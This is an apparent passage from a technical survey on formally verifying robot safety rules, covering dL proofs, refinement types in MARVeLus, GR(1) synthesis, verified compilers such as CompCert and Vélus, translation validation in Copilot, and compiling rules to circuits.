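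d ≥ εv + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b)

Expanding the square gives

(v + Aε)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv)

and adding the distance covered while accelerating gives

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The right-hand side is the missing expression `safe`. The program uses > instead of ≥, which is slightly stricter. The condition also covers gentler accelerations and shorter intervals, because the required distance grows with acceleration and interval length.

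For a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, accelerates at up to 1 and decides every 0.1 seconds, the rule gives

0.25 + 1.5 × (0.005 + 0.1) = 0.4075 metres

A programmer who compared d only with the braking distance of 0.25 metres would let this robot accelerate when it was 0.30 metres from the obstacle. A tenth of a second later, it would be 0.195 metres away and moving at 1.1 metres per second, and would need 0.3025 metres to stop. Even if it braked then, it would hit the obstacle at about 0.66 metres per second.

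The Lustre program shown earlier computes the same expression, with T for ε and B for b. The proof holds for all values of the constants, but a particular robot is safe only if its constants are accurate. If a wet floor halves the braking rate to 1 metre per second squared, the required distance rises to 0.71 metres, and a robot that still relies on 0.4075 metres can crash.

The model includes the option to stand still because a robot that had stopped close to the obstacle could otherwise only brake, which would make its speed negative. The model excludes negative speeds, so time in the model could not advance. The theorem would still be true, but it would not cover anything that happens after the robot stops.

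### Proofs for ground robots

Real robots turn, and the things around them move. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) proved safety for robots that steer and accelerate in two dimensions. They checked the proofs with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL. Their models are based on the dynamic window approach, which RHINO used.

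Mitsch and colleagues define four kinds of safety, which divide the responsibility for a collision differently between the robot and the obstacle.

| Kind of safety | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static | It never hits a stationary obstacle | They do not move |
| Passive | It is at rest in any collision | They stay below a known speed |
| Passive friendly | It also leaves others enough room to avoid it | They can brake at a known minimum rate and react within a known time |
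| Passive orientation | It is responsible only for the directions its sensors cover, such as front and sides | Whoever hits it from behind is responsible |

Passive safety still permits dangerous behaviour. A robot could drive in front of a forklift and stop there, too close for the forklift to avoid it. Passive friendly safety excludes this, but the robot's designer has to know more about forklifts.

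The team also proved versions that allow for limited errors in sensing and in carrying out commands. Because a robot could be safe by never moving, other proofs show that a robot with these safety margins can still reach waypoints and cross intersections.

A proof about the algorithm does not cover the code that implements it. In an earlier version of the paper, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) describe a separate project that used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify a C program for the dynamic window approach. That project proved that the program matched its specification, but argued only on paper that the resulting motion was safe. The proof about the algorithm and the proof about the program together cover more than either does alone, but nobody has joined them into a single proof.

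Attempting a proof can also expose a bad design. KeYmaera's *Case Study* describes how researchers proved that a surgical robot's control algorithm was unsafe in general. They worked out exactly what could go wrong, designed a new algorithm and produced a machine-checked proof that it is safe for all possible inputs.

All these guarantees apply to the model. The 2016 paper states that collisions can never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model". A robot does not fit the model if its wheels slip or its controller misses a deadline. Engineers also can't run a dL program directly on a robot, because a model that leaves choices open does not determine which command to send. They have to write a separate controller or use a tool such as VeriPhy to generate executable code from the model.

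### Proving safety with types in MARVeLus

MARVeLus avoids that gap by verifying the same program that runs on the robot. Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues (2022) introduced the language in *Synchronous Programming and Refinement Types in Robotics*. MARVeLus extends Zélus, a descendant of Lustre, so its programs also compute one value per variable per tick.

Most typed languages let a programmer declare that a variable is a number. A refinement type adds a condition, as in `{v: float | v > 0.}`, the type of positive numbers. The MARVeLus compiler turns each condition into a logical formula and uses a solver, Z3, to search for values that make its negation true. If none exist, the condition always holds. Otherwise, the program does not compile, and the programmer gets the values as a counterexample.

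The compiler uses induction for variables that change over time. Suppose x starts at 0 and grows by 1 each tick, and its type requires x ≥ 0. The compiler checks that 0 ≥ 0 and that x ≥ 0 implies x + 1 ≥ 0. For the second check, Z3 searches for an x with x ≥ 0 and x + 1 < 0 and finds none. Together, the two checks prove that x ≥ 0 at every tick.

The 2022 program makes a small wheeled robot brake before a stationary obstacle. Its speed of 0.8 metres per second and braking rate of 0.136 metres per second squared are scaled down from those of a car. The property that matters is d > 0, but the compiler cannot prove it by induction, because Z3 can always pick a robot that is a hair's breadth from the obstacle and moving at full speed. The team therefore had to add the invariant

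d − v²/(2b) − v·dt/2 > 0

where dt is the length of a tick. This is the invariant from the dL proof with a correction. In the MARVeLus model, the robot keeps its old speed for a whole tick and then changes it abruptly, which makes the braking distance longer by v·dt/2, or 4 centimetres at the starting speed. The team also needed a condition on the previous decision. A command computed in one tick takes effect in the next, so a robot that is already too close must already be braking.

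On the real robot, sensor readings replace the model's values for distance and speed. The construct `x models y` marks where this happens. The compiler verifies x, the robot uses y, and the programmer is responsible for making sure the two agree.

Chen and colleagues placed the robot 5 metres from an obstacle and ran the program. In the trial they plot, it stopped about 0.2 metres from where the simulation predicted. They suspect the difference came from the long ticks and the laser scanner, which updated only about five times a second while the program ran ten times a second. The trial tested the controller more than the physics, because unverified software simulated the slow braking of a car by setting the motor speed.

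A later version handles a vehicle ahead that may brake at any moment. Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types*, use this stopping distance for the robot that follows:

v²/(2b) + (1 + A/b)(2v·dt + 2A·dt²) + v·dt/2

The first two terms are the stopping rule derived above with ε equal to two ticks, and the last is the same correction as before. The robot brakes if it would otherwise stop beyond the point where the vehicle ahead would stop. The program has 89 lines, 37 of which are specification, and the compiler usually verifies it in under 1.3 seconds on a laptop.

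In the verified model, the leader always drives at constant speed and then brakes as hard as it can. Chen and colleagues argue that this is the worst case and that milder behaviour is therefore safe too. The argument is plausible, but the compiler does not check it.

They ran ten trials with a leader that brakes to a stop, ten with one that only slows down and ten with one that never moves. The robots never collided, and the smallest final gaps were 0.34, 0.70 and 0.28 metres, respectively. The team had set the controller to keep half a metre more distance than the proof requires, to allow for imprecision. With a stationary leader, the robot came up to 0.22 metres closer than that setting should allow. Without the extra margin, an error of that size could have caused a collision despite the proof.

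The proof also treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact, and it assumes that communication is perfect and that the unverified compiler and drivers work correctly. Finding the invariants is the main burden on the programmer. Similar languages have tools that find some invariants automatically, but MARVeLus does not yet include one. When Z3 reports a counterexample, someone has to decide whether it is a real fault or an impossible situation that a further condition should exclude.

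### Building a controller from its specification

Synthesis removes the need to write the controller by hand. The engineer specifies what the robot must achieve and under what assumptions, and a tool either produces a controller that meets the specification or shows that none exists.

For specifications in unrestricted LTL, the time this takes can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, describe a restricted form that is much cheaper. It is called GR(1), for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", and its core is

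(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

GF means "again and again, for ever". Each p is an assumption about the surroundings and each q is a goal for the system. The engineer can add initial conditions and rules about single steps. In a lift example, one step rule is that the lift moves at most one floor at a time, and one goal is that it answers every call.

The tool treats the problem as a game. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs, such as which buttons people press, and the system responds with its outputs. The tool computes the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. For each goal, it finds the states from which the system can force a visit to that goal in one step, then in two, and so on. It discards states from which the system could reach one goal but not continue to the next. States from which the system can keep an assumption false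 forever also count as winning. If the system can win from the start, the tool builds a controller from these results. The controller steers the system to goal q₁, then q₂, and so on, returning to q₁ after the last goal.

With N possible states, this takes on the order of m·n·N² operations on sets of states. N doubles with every true-or-false variable, so synthesis also suffers from state explosion.

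A simplified stopping rule shows what a designer can learn from a failed attempt. Let the input `clear` be true when the path is free, and let `drive` be an output.

G(¬clear → ¬drive)

GF drive

A specification might require that a robot never drive when the path is blocked, but that it drive infinitely often. This specification is unrealisable, meaning that no controller can guarantee it, because the path could stay blocked for ever. The designer must either drop the requirement to drive or add the assumption GF clear, which means that the path is clear infinitely often. Under that assumption, a controller that drives whenever the path is clear satisfies the specification.

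Human rules can conflict in the same way. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cite two official driving handbooks from Singapore, one of which advises keeping a metre away from parked vehicles while the other forbids crossing a solid double white line. In a narrow lane, a car cannot pass a badly parked vehicle without breaking one of these rules. It could obey both by waiting behind the vehicle forever, so a synthesis tool would report the conflict only if the specification also required the car to make progress.

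The cause of a failure is often much harder to find than in these examples. Bloem and colleagues found that mistakes in a specification show up quickly, because either the specification is unrealisable or the resulting system behaves nonsensically, but that they are hard to trace. Other researchers have built tools that extract the conflicting parts of a specification.

Bloem and colleagues tested the method on an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared connection on a chip. Their tool produced the arbiter's gates directly from the specification. The specification was easier to read than a circuit description, and the help desk of ARM, the company behind the standard the arbiter follows, quickly found errors in an early draft of it. Synthesis took a few seconds for two devices, about an hour and a half for ten and 21 hours for twelve. The circuit for ten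 devices was about a hundred times larger than one designed by hand, whose size hardly depends on the number of devices. For a robot's chip, synthesis therefore looks practical only for small pieces of decision logic.

The controllers also have two weaknesses that matter for safety. First, once the surroundings violate an assumption, the controller may do anything. If a specification assumes that obstacles never appear less than a metre away and a child steps out at half a metre, the specification allows the robot to drive on. Later algorithms produce more reasonable behaviour in such cases. Second, a controller can satisfy the formula by making an assumption false. If the specification assumes that a door opens again and again, a robot that can hold the door shut satisfies the formula by doing so for ever. Designers therefore have to check that the robot cannot make their assumptions false.

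GR(1) doesn't model momentum, so something else has to compute `clear` from the speed and distance. Bloem and colleagues report that robotics researchers have combined their algorithm with continuous control, for example to control cars searching for a parking space.

### Which method suits which rule

The methods make different assumptions about the world and leave different work to people.

| Method | What it assumes about the world | What people have to supply |
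|---|---|---|
| Model checking in BehaVerify | Every quantity has finitely many values, and the surroundings change only between ticks | The behaviour tree, a model of the surroundings and the specification |
| Proof in dL | Motion follows the differential equations, and the limits on braking, acceleration and delay are right | The model, the invariant and help for the prover |
| Types in MARVeLus | Motion follows a formula for each tick, and readings and arithmetic are exact | The program and its invariants |
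| GR(1) synthesis | The surroundings meet the stated assumptions, and a finite set of states describes everything relevant | The specification, and time to debug it |

dL gives the strongest result for the stopping rule because it covers the motion between decisions and every choice of constants, and someone has to find the invariant only once. MARVeLus proves less about the motion, but its proof applies to the program the robot runs, so nobody can make a mistake copying the rule from a model into code. Model checking and synthesis need no invariants from the engineer, so they are better suited to rules about the order of tasks, where designs change often and physics matters less.

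A delivery robot needs both kinds of rule. An engineer could prove the stopping rule in dL and then use a single variable, `clear`, in a behaviour tree that BehaVerify checks. The two proofs can be combined only if `clear` is true exactly when d exceeds the distance in the stopping rule, and if the tree reads it at least once every ε seconds. Neither BehaVerify nor KeYmaera X checks these conditions, so the engineer has to establish them separately.

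## Compiling the rules with a proof

An engineer proves that the stopping rule is safe as written in the source code, but the robot runs the compiler's output. In languages such as C, even a correct compiler can produce machine code for which the proof no longer holds.

### How a compiler can delete a safety check

C leaves some operations undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. If a program performs one, the language standard places no requirement on what the program does. Compilers make code faster by assuming that undefined operations never happen and simplifying the program accordingly.

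The programmer Raymond Chen, in *Undefined behavior can result in time travel*, gives an example that carries over easily to robots. Suppose a robot has a table of the four commands it may carry out and looks up every new command in it:

```
int allowed[4];

bool is_allowed(int command) {
  for (int i = 0; i <= 4; i++)
    if (allowed[i] == command) return true;
  return false;
}
```

The programmer wrote `<=` instead of `<`, so the loop can run a fifth time and read `allowed[4]`, which does not exist. That read is undefined behaviour, so an optimising compiler may assume the fifth pass never happens. The loop must then find the command in the first four passes and return true. The compiler can therefore replace the whole function with `return true`, and the robot accepts every command.

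Code from a simpler compiler would read whatever follows the table in memory, and the function would nearly always reject a forbidden command. Tests with optimisation switched off would therefore probably miss the mistake.

The same reasoning has caused real vulnerabilities. *SoK* (2018), a survey of tools that detect such errors, describes one recorded in 2009. The program used a pointer before checking that it was valid, so the compiler could assume it was valid and drop the check.

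Compilers also make mistakes. *CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini et al., 2026) collects 280 small C programs in which GCC or LLVM introduced a security problem. In 25 of them, the main problem was that the compiler worsened the effects of undefined behaviour. In another 28, it interfered with a runtime protection, for example by leaving out an array check the programmer had requested. The programs come from selected bug reports, so these numbers don't show how common such problems are.

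### The correctness theorem

Write S ⇓ B for "program S runs with behaviour B". The behaviour records the program's inputs and outputs and whether it finishes, runs for ever or "goes wrong" by performing an undefined operation. For CompCert, Leroy proves that for every source program S and compiled program C,

if Comp(S) = OK(C), S ⇓ B and B does not go wrong, then C ⇓ B

The earlier argument about traces relies on the opposite direction, in which every behaviour of the compiled program is a behaviour of the source. For CompCert the two directions are equivalent because its programs are deterministic. If the compiled program shares a behaviour with the source on given inputs, it has no other behaviour on those inputs. Leroy proves the direction from source to compiled program because the proof can then follow the source program one step at a time.

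The method is called simulation. The prover defines a relation s ~ t between states of the source program and states of the compiled program, and then shows that every step preserves it:

if s ~ t and s moves to s′ with output e, then t can move to some t′ with the same output e, and s′ ~ t′

If the two programs also start in related states, then by induction their whole runs produce the same outputs. In many passes, one source step corresponds to several steps of the compiled program.

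Choosing the relation takes most of the ingenuity. One example is the pass that assigns variables to registers, the few storage places inside a processor. Here is part of the stopping rule, leaving out the part that keeps the brakes on and treating each line as a single instruction. The speed `v` starts in register R1 and the distance `d` in R2.

| Step | Source program | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|
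| 1 | `top = v + A*T` | `R3 = R1 + A*T` |
| 2 | `need = distance(v, top)` | `R1 = distance(R1, R3)` |
| 3 | `brake = need > d` | `R3 = R1 > R2` |

Leroy's relation requires a variable to equal its register only while the variable is live, meaning that the program may still use its current value. After step 2, the live variables are `need` and `d`, and both match their registers. The variable `v` no longer matches R1, which now holds `need`, but this is harmless because nothing reads `v` again. A relation that required every variable to equal its register would fail here.

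Suppose a faulty compiler puts `need` in R2 at step 2. This overwrites `d`, which is still live, so the relation fails and the proof cannot be completed. On the robot, step 3 would compare R2 with itself. No number is greater than itself, so the robot would never start braking.

CompCert, a verified compiler, uses translation validation for register allocation. An unverified program chooses the registers, because good methods for this are difficult to prove correct. A small verified checker then confirms that no two interfering variables share a register. If the check fails, compilation stops.

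The theorem does not protect the faulty `is_allowed` function, because a run that reads past the table goes wrong. CompCert does define some operations that standard C leaves undefined. For example, an integer that grows too large wraps round to a negative number. This is predictable but can still be dangerous, since a negative `need` would make the robot act as if it had plenty of room.

The theorem doesn't cover running time either, because B records what the program outputs but not when.

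### What CompCert cost

By 2009, CompCert had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. Of those lines, 14% were the compiler's algorithms, 10% defined its languages, and 76% were proof. A typical pass needed between 1,500 and 3,000 lines for its specification and proof, which suggests how much work adding a pass to a robot DSL's compiler might take.

On a small set of benchmarks, programs compiled by CompCert ran 12% slower on average than those compiled by GCC at its `-O2` optimisation level. CompCert has fewer optimisations than ordinary compilers because each optimisation needs a proof.

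Besides the assembler and linker, users have to trust the tools that build CompCert itself. Coq translates the verified compiler into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler makes it executable. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists a further assumption that is easy to overlook in a robot. If CompCert compiles the stopping rule and GCC compiles the motor driver, the two compilers have to agree on how the rule and the driver pass values to each other.

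### From Lustre to machine code with Vélus

Vélus is a verified compiler for Lustre, the language used for the stopping rule shown earlier. It translates Lustre into Clight, a form of C that CompCert accepts, and CompCert compiles the Clight to assembly.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) summarises how Vélus compiles Lustre. Vélus first turns equations about streams into descriptions of how the program's state changes at each tick. It then turns each Lustre node into an object with its own memory, a `reset` method that sets the memory to its starting value and a `step` method that processes one tick. For the stopping rule, the memory would hold the previous value of `brake`, and `step` would take `v` and `d` and return the new value. The last translation produces Clight. According to *The CoCompiler* (2025),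 every intermediate language has a formal semantics and every phase has a proof that it preserves meaning.

The final theorem connects the streams in the Lustre program directly to the inputs and outputs of the assembly code, so nobody has to check the intermediate C for undefined behaviour or trust that two proofs use the same semantics for C.

In *Verified Compilation of Synchronous Dataflow with State Machines*, Bourke, Pesin and Pouzet extended the language and the proof to state machines and resettable blocks. This brings Vélus closer to robot DSLs such as RoboSim, which also describe behaviour with state machines.

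Vélus has taken much longer to develop than a small robotics team could devote to a compiler. *Inlining in a Verified Synchronous Language Compiler* (Patiachvili, 2025) dates the introduction of Vélus to 2016 and lists three doctoral theses on it. The talk also describes work on inlining, a routine step in ordinary compilers that replaces a call to a node with the node's contents.

Industry mostly uses Scade, which compiles a language similar to Lustre. *Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* (2026) notes that Scade is qualified under DO-331, an aviation standard, so engineers can use it for safety-critical systems. Qualification is based on evidence such as documented development and testing, whereas Vélus has a theorem that covers every program it compiles.

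Vélus preserves the machine's rounded arithmetic, so the engineer still has to show that rounding never makes `need` too small, perhaps by adding a margin.

### Checking each translation in Copilot

Copilot, NASA's DSL for monitors, takes an approach that requires less work. Like Lustre, it describes streams of values. Programmers write Copilot programs inside Haskell, a general-purpose language, and can use all of Haskell to build a monitor, but the monitor itself always runs in a fixed amount of memory.

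The Copilot project initially aimed to build and fly monitors, and had little money left for verifying the compiler. *Experience Report* (Pike, Wegmann and colleagues, 2012) describes how the team checked the compiler instead. They generated random Copilot programs, compiled them and compared the results with those of an interpreter. They also produced C in two different ways and compared the two versions with a model checker. These checks can find many faults, but neither proves that the C matches the original monitor.

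CopilotVerifier, which Scott and colleagues built, supplies that proof for each monitor by translation validation. Their main example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. Slightly simplified, the Copilot program is

```
temps   = [19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5] ++ celsius
average = sum 5 temps / 5

trigger "heaton"  (average < 18)
trigger "heatoff" (average > 21)
```

The operator `++` puts five starting values in front of the stream of sensor readings. A trigger calls a function outside the monitor whenever its condition is true, in this case to switch the heating on or off.

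A stream never ends, but the average needs only five values at a time. The compiler therefore stores them in a ring buffer, an array in which each new value replaces the oldest:

```
float buf[5] = {19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5};
int idx = 0;
#define AT(i) buf[(idx + i) % 5]

void step(void) {
  float avg = (AT(0) + AT(1) + AT(2) + AT(3) + AT(4)) / 5;
  if (avg < 18) heaton(avg);
  if (avg > 21) heatoff(avg);
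  buf[idx] = temperature * 0.588 - 50;
  idx = (idx + 1) % 5;
}
```

The variable `idx` marks the oldest value, and `%` gives the remainder after division, so the index returns to 0 after 4. The second-to-last line converts the sensor's reading, a number from 0 to 255, to degrees Celsius.

Suppose the first two readings are 38.2 and 5.9 degrees. In the first step the average is still 19.5, so the program sends no command, and 38.2 replaces the first value in the buffer. In the second step the average is 23.2, so the program calls `heatoff` and then stores 5.9. In the third step the average is 20.5, and the program sends no new command. Each reading affects the decision one tick late. If an engineer wrote a stopping rule this way, the ε in its safety proof would have to include the delay.

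#### The bisimulation

CopilotVerifier proves that the two programs call the same triggers with the same values at every tick. The proof is a bisimulation, which works like a simulation in both directions, so each program can match every step of the other. For a buffer of length k, the relation at tick n is

temps(n + i) = buf[(idx + i) mod k] for every i from 0 to k − 1

The verifier first checks that the relation holds at the start, which for the thermostat means comparing five pairs of numbers. It must then show that any step from related states leads to related states and calls the same triggers. The values in the buffer could be anything by then, so the verifier represents them with symbols. A tool called Crucible runs the C code on these symbols and produces formulas for the new contents of the buffer, and another part of the verifier does the same for the streams.

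The formulas go to an SMT solver, by default Z3, which also checks conditions for MARVeLus. For each pair of values that should be equal, the solver searches for a case in which they differ.

The thermostat's step produces 44 such tasks. Ten compare values, thirty confirm that the program never reads or writes outside the buffer, and four concern the triggers. The solver handles each task separately because it cannot carry out the induction that extends the result from one step to all steps. That induction is built into the verifier's design.

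#### Faults, costs and flights

Scott and colleagues tried the verifier on Copilot's own test programs and found several faults in the compiler, which its developers have since fixed. Some made the C code use memory incorrectly, and random tests would probably have missed some of these. Another affected `signum`, which gives the sign of a number. For an input of 0, it returned 0 in Copilot but 1 in the generated C. A robot that used `signum` to choose its steering direction would have turned when it should have gone straight.

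The project took just under a year. The verifier has 1,854 lines of code, plus 871 lines added to an existing Copilot library. It has since checked monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, on drones flown at NASA's Langley Research Center. Scott and colleagues also verified a monitor that detects when a drone gets too close to another aircraft, and the solver proved the one interesting goal in that verification in less than a second.

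Verification takes little effort partly because the verifier trusts several components without proof. It assumes that Crucible and the solver are correct, that its semantics for Copilot are right, and that the functions the triggers call do not interfere with the monitor's memory. It also relies on the compiler Clang and checks Clang's output only with optimisation switched off, so the proof does not cover any optimisation that engineers turn on for the code they install. Compiling the C with CompCert would close much of this gap, and Scott and colleagues plan to reconsider this option. Perez, Goodloe and Dedden, in *Runtime Verification of Hard Realtime Systems with Copilot*, note that Copilot can also generate hardware descriptions, but CopilotVerifier checks only the C.

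A correct translation can also fail the check. By default, the verifier treats operations on fractional numbers as black boxes and checks only that both programs apply the same ones in the same order. If the C code added the five temperatures in a different order, the proof would fail even if the effect on the sum were negligible. The proof can also fail because the verifier considers states that the program can never reach, such as an array index of 7 when the index only alternates between 0 and 1. The programmer then has to add an assumption that rules them out. The verifier doesn't prove this assumption, so a false one can make the result worthless.

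### Two methods in one nuclear toolchain

Engineers already combine translation validation with a verified compiler to build software for nuclear power plants. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a graphical DSL from the French company Framatome for systems such as reactor protection. Engineers connect ready-made blocks, such as adders and switches, with lines that carry signals. A generator turns the diagram into C, and CompCert compiles the C for an ARM processor.

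A separate program compares the generator's output with the diagram each time the generator runs, since nobody has proved the generator itself correct. It checks that both contain the same blocks with the same connections, and that each block runs after the blocks whose results it needs. Blocks that do not depend on each other may run in any order. If the stopping rule were such a diagram, the check would reject code that compared `need` with `d` before computing the new value of `need`, because the robot would then rely on an old result.

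The generator and the checker share no code, so a single programming mistake is unlikely to affect both. Trust in the checker rests on this independence rather than on a machine-checked proof that it is correct. Checking is also easier here than comparing arbitrary programs, because the blocks are already qualified and compiled, and the generated code mostly calls them in sequence.

Berard and Kreckel also looked at how fast the compiled code runs. The generated C copies many small pieces of data, and CompCert handled these copies slowly, using code outside its proof. Berard and Kreckel extended an offshoot of CompCert with a verified method that merges neighbouring copies. This method and a better ordering of the variables together made the functions that read inputs 1.9 times as fast on average. The method also moved most of the unverified copying code into the proof. Framatome has not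 yet adopted the change in its product.

### Compilers that supply a proof with each program

A certifying compiler produces a proof with each compiled program. The proof usually shows that the program has a particular property, such as never using memory incorrectly, rather than that it matches its source. The recipient runs a small checker on the proof and needs to trust only the checker and the statement of the property. Leroy notes that the compiler needs no verification.

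For a robot, the property could be that the program always commands braking when `need` exceeds `d`. The robot could then check each update for this property before installing it, even if the update came from a company its owner did not trust. A faulty compiler could cause the robot to reject an update, but not to accept one that violates the property.

This is difficult because the compiler has to produce a complete proof for every program. Copilot's developers tried something similar by generating C with a formal description of what each function should do. Another tool then tried to prove that each function matched its description. Scott and colleagues report that people sometimes had to edit the descriptions by hand before the proofs succeeded.

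### Choosing a method for a robot DSL

A small robot DSL is likely to change often in its first years, as roboticists discover what they need. This favours translation validation. If the developers change how the compiler arranges its output, they may have to adjust the validator, but they do not have to repair a proof about every possible program. They also need to check only the programs they install, which may be few. The main risk is that the validator rejects a correct program shortly before a deadline, so the language should be simple enough for this to be rare.

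A verified compiler makes more sense once the language is stable and many people use it. Its users never have to interpret a failed proof. If the DSL can be translated into Lustre, much of the work is already done, because Vélus and CompCert provide verified compilation from Lustre to machine code. Certifying compilers are the best choice when the robot's owner needs assurance about one or two properties and has no reason to trust the supplier's tools.

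AI may change this balance, because the person-years quoted above are for proofs that people wrote, and AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs. Compiler proofs suit them well, since Coq rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. In CompCert, 76% of the lines are proof, and an AI system could in principle write them without anyone having to read them. People would still have to read the language definitions and the theorem statement. If proofs become easy to write and repair, a verified compiler could be practical even for a language that changes every month.

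Most robot DSLs, including RoboChart, RoboSim and MARVeLus, currently use none of these methods. Similarly, Scott and colleagues report that most monitoring frameworks other than Copilot do not verify their compiled code. An engineer can therefore prove a robot's rules safe in several of these languages, but has to trust the code generator to preserve that safety.

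## Turning the rules into a circuit

A circuit made only for a robot's rules can carry them out without a processor or an operating system. Even machine code that provably matches the rules needs a processor to run on, and usually an operating system that decides when it runs.

### What hardware buys and costs

The main advantage of a circuit is predictable timing. A processor has other jobs besides evaluating the stopping rule. If the operating system pauses the rule while the robot updates its map, the next decision comes late, and the safety proof covers only robots whose decisions are at most ε seconds apart. Speed matters less, because even a cheap processor can evaluate the rule in far less than a tenth of a second, and a laser scanner that reports ten times a second provides no new data between reports.

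A dedicated circuit performs only one task, so its result is ready after the same number of clock ticks every time. In *Mapping CSP Models to Hardware using CLaSH*, Kuipers, Wester and colleagues (2016) suggest moving a robot's safety layer from the processor to an FPGA, so that the layer no longer depends on the processor switching to it in time. They would also like to move the control loop, which would remove irregular delays between the controller and the sensors and motors.

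Hardware also separates the rule from the software it checks. In *Copilot*, a talk on NASA's DSL for monitors, Scott argues that a monitor belongs in its own fault-containment region, a part of the system that failures elsewhere cannot reach. Many critical systems, including some spacecraft avionics, already run on FPGAs. However, the monitor's inputs must also be independent of the software it checks. If the monitor gets the robot's speed from the navigation program instead of the wheel sensor, a bug in that program can give the monitor the wrong speed too.

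The trusted base also changes. It no longer includes an operating system, but it does include synthesis tools, which have bugs of their own.

One difficulty is area, the amount of chip a circuit takes up. Software can reuse the same adder, whereas the simplest circuit for a formula has a separate adder for each addition. Arithmetic with fractions is another difficulty, because most robot software uses floating-point numbers, which need much larger circuits than whole numbers do. Kuipers and colleagues note that most controllers require floating-point numbers and that Clash, their hardware language, did not support them.

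Mistakes are also harder to correct in hardware. If a warehouse lays a smoother floor and its robots now brake at 1.5 metres per second squared instead of 2, engineers can update a software rule by changing one number, but they have to replace a custom chip that has the old number built in. They can reload an FPGA, but they have to protect the loading mechanism, because anyone who can change the circuit can remove the rule. Hardware therefore suits a few short rules that rarely change.

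### Rex, Gapps and Ruler

The idea of compiling a robot's rules to a circuit is about forty years old. At the time, many AI researchers wanted robots to store facts as logical formulas and derive new ones while moving. This was often too slow for a robot that had to react quickly. Rosenschein and Kaelbling moved the reasoning into the compiler, so the robot only had to update a circuit.

They built three languages. In Rex, a programmer describes a circuit directly and uses the programming language Lisp to generate the repetitive parts. Ruler and Gapps build on Rex. The programmer uses Ruler to describe what the robot should keep track of and Gapps to describe what it should do.

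#### What it means for a circuit to carry information

The approach needed a definition of knowledge that did not involve stored formulas. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defines knowledge as a correlation between the state of the machine and the state of its surroundings. Kaelbling and Rosenschein's *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* states the definition this way: a variable x carries the information that p in a world state s if p is true in every world state where x has the same value as in s.

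A bit connected to a robot's bumper carries the information that the robot is touching something if the robot is touching something in every possible state where the bit is 1. If a short circuit could also set the bit to 1, the bit does not carry that information. The information a bit carries therefore depends on which states count as possible, and the designer decides this by describing the world. This description serves the same purpose as the assumptions A in the earlier argument about traces.

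Under this definition, a circuit carries all the logical consequences of its information without computing them. If the bumper bit carries the information that the robot is touching something, it also carries the information that the path is not clear. Engineers can also design the parts separately, because if one register carries p and another carries q, the pair carries "p and q".

#### Deriving a circuit for wet ground

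*Rosenschein and Kaelbling – situated automata*, a web page from 1994, quotes a small example by Kaelbling. The programmer tells Ruler that an input bit is on only when it is raining, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. They then ask for an output bit that is on only when the ground is wet.

To make the example complete, add an input `sun` that is off only if the sun has not come out since the last tick. In the notation of Lustre, a suitable circuit is

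```
wet = rain or (false -> (pre wet and not sun))
```

The proof is by induction. At the first tick, `wet` is on only if `rain` is on, and then the ground is wet because it is raining. At any later tick, `wet` can be on for the same reason, or because it was on one tick earlier and the sun has not come out. In the second case, the induction hypothesis implies that the ground was wet one tick earlier, and it has stayed wet.

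When the bit is off, the ground may still be wet from rain that fell before the robot started. The equation has the same form as the part of the stopping rule that keeps the brakes on until the robot has stopped.

Rosenschein's general construction works the same way. If u is the current input and v the stored value, the next stored value is

f(u, v) = R(S(M_in(u) ∩ M(v)))

M_in(u) and M(v) are the meanings of the input u and the stored value v, expressed as sets of situations. S computes what must be true one tick later, and R selects the stored value that captures as much of this as possible. Rosenschein and Kaelbling prove by induction that the stored value always matches the world, provided that the inputs mean what the designer said they mean.

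The last condition is strong. In another of their examples, a register holds a lower bound on the age of someone called Fred. If one source shows that Fred is at least 14 and another that he is at least 18, the circuit keeps the larger number. Similarly, if one laser scanner reported that an obstacle was at least 2 metres away and a second reported at least 3 metres, the same method would keep 3 metres. This is correct if both reports are true. But if dirt on the second scanner hides the obstacle, the robot relies on the wrong report. An engineer who doubts the scanners would keep the smaller number instead.

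Rosenschein and Irani tried to extend the theory to uncertain information, but uncertain information from separate parts cannot simply be combined. A fact can be very likely given the contents of one register and very unlikely given the contents of two. They built a prototype in which the designer states probability bounds that hold whatever the other registers contain.

#### Goals in Gapps

A Gapps program consists of a main goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. The compiler turns these into pairs of conditions and actions, and then into a circuit that outputs the action for the first condition that is true.

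The 1990 report gives the example of a robot with three goals, in order of priority: it must not crash, it must get a block into a certain room, and it must not bother people. It normally pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, where pushing would mean hitting a wall, the robot gives up its lowest-priority goal and asks someone to move the block. Once the block is free, the robot goes back to pushing. The compiler works out in advance which action suits which condition, so the programmer does not have to foresee this sequence.

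Kaelbling (1988) reports in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* that the compilation method is correct in the sense that whenever a condition in the compiled program is true, its action "leads to" the goal. This guarantee is weak for a goal such as "get the block into the room". An action leads to such a goal if it is compatible with the robot eventually reaching it, so doing nothing may qualify. A program with no actions also satisfies the guarantee.

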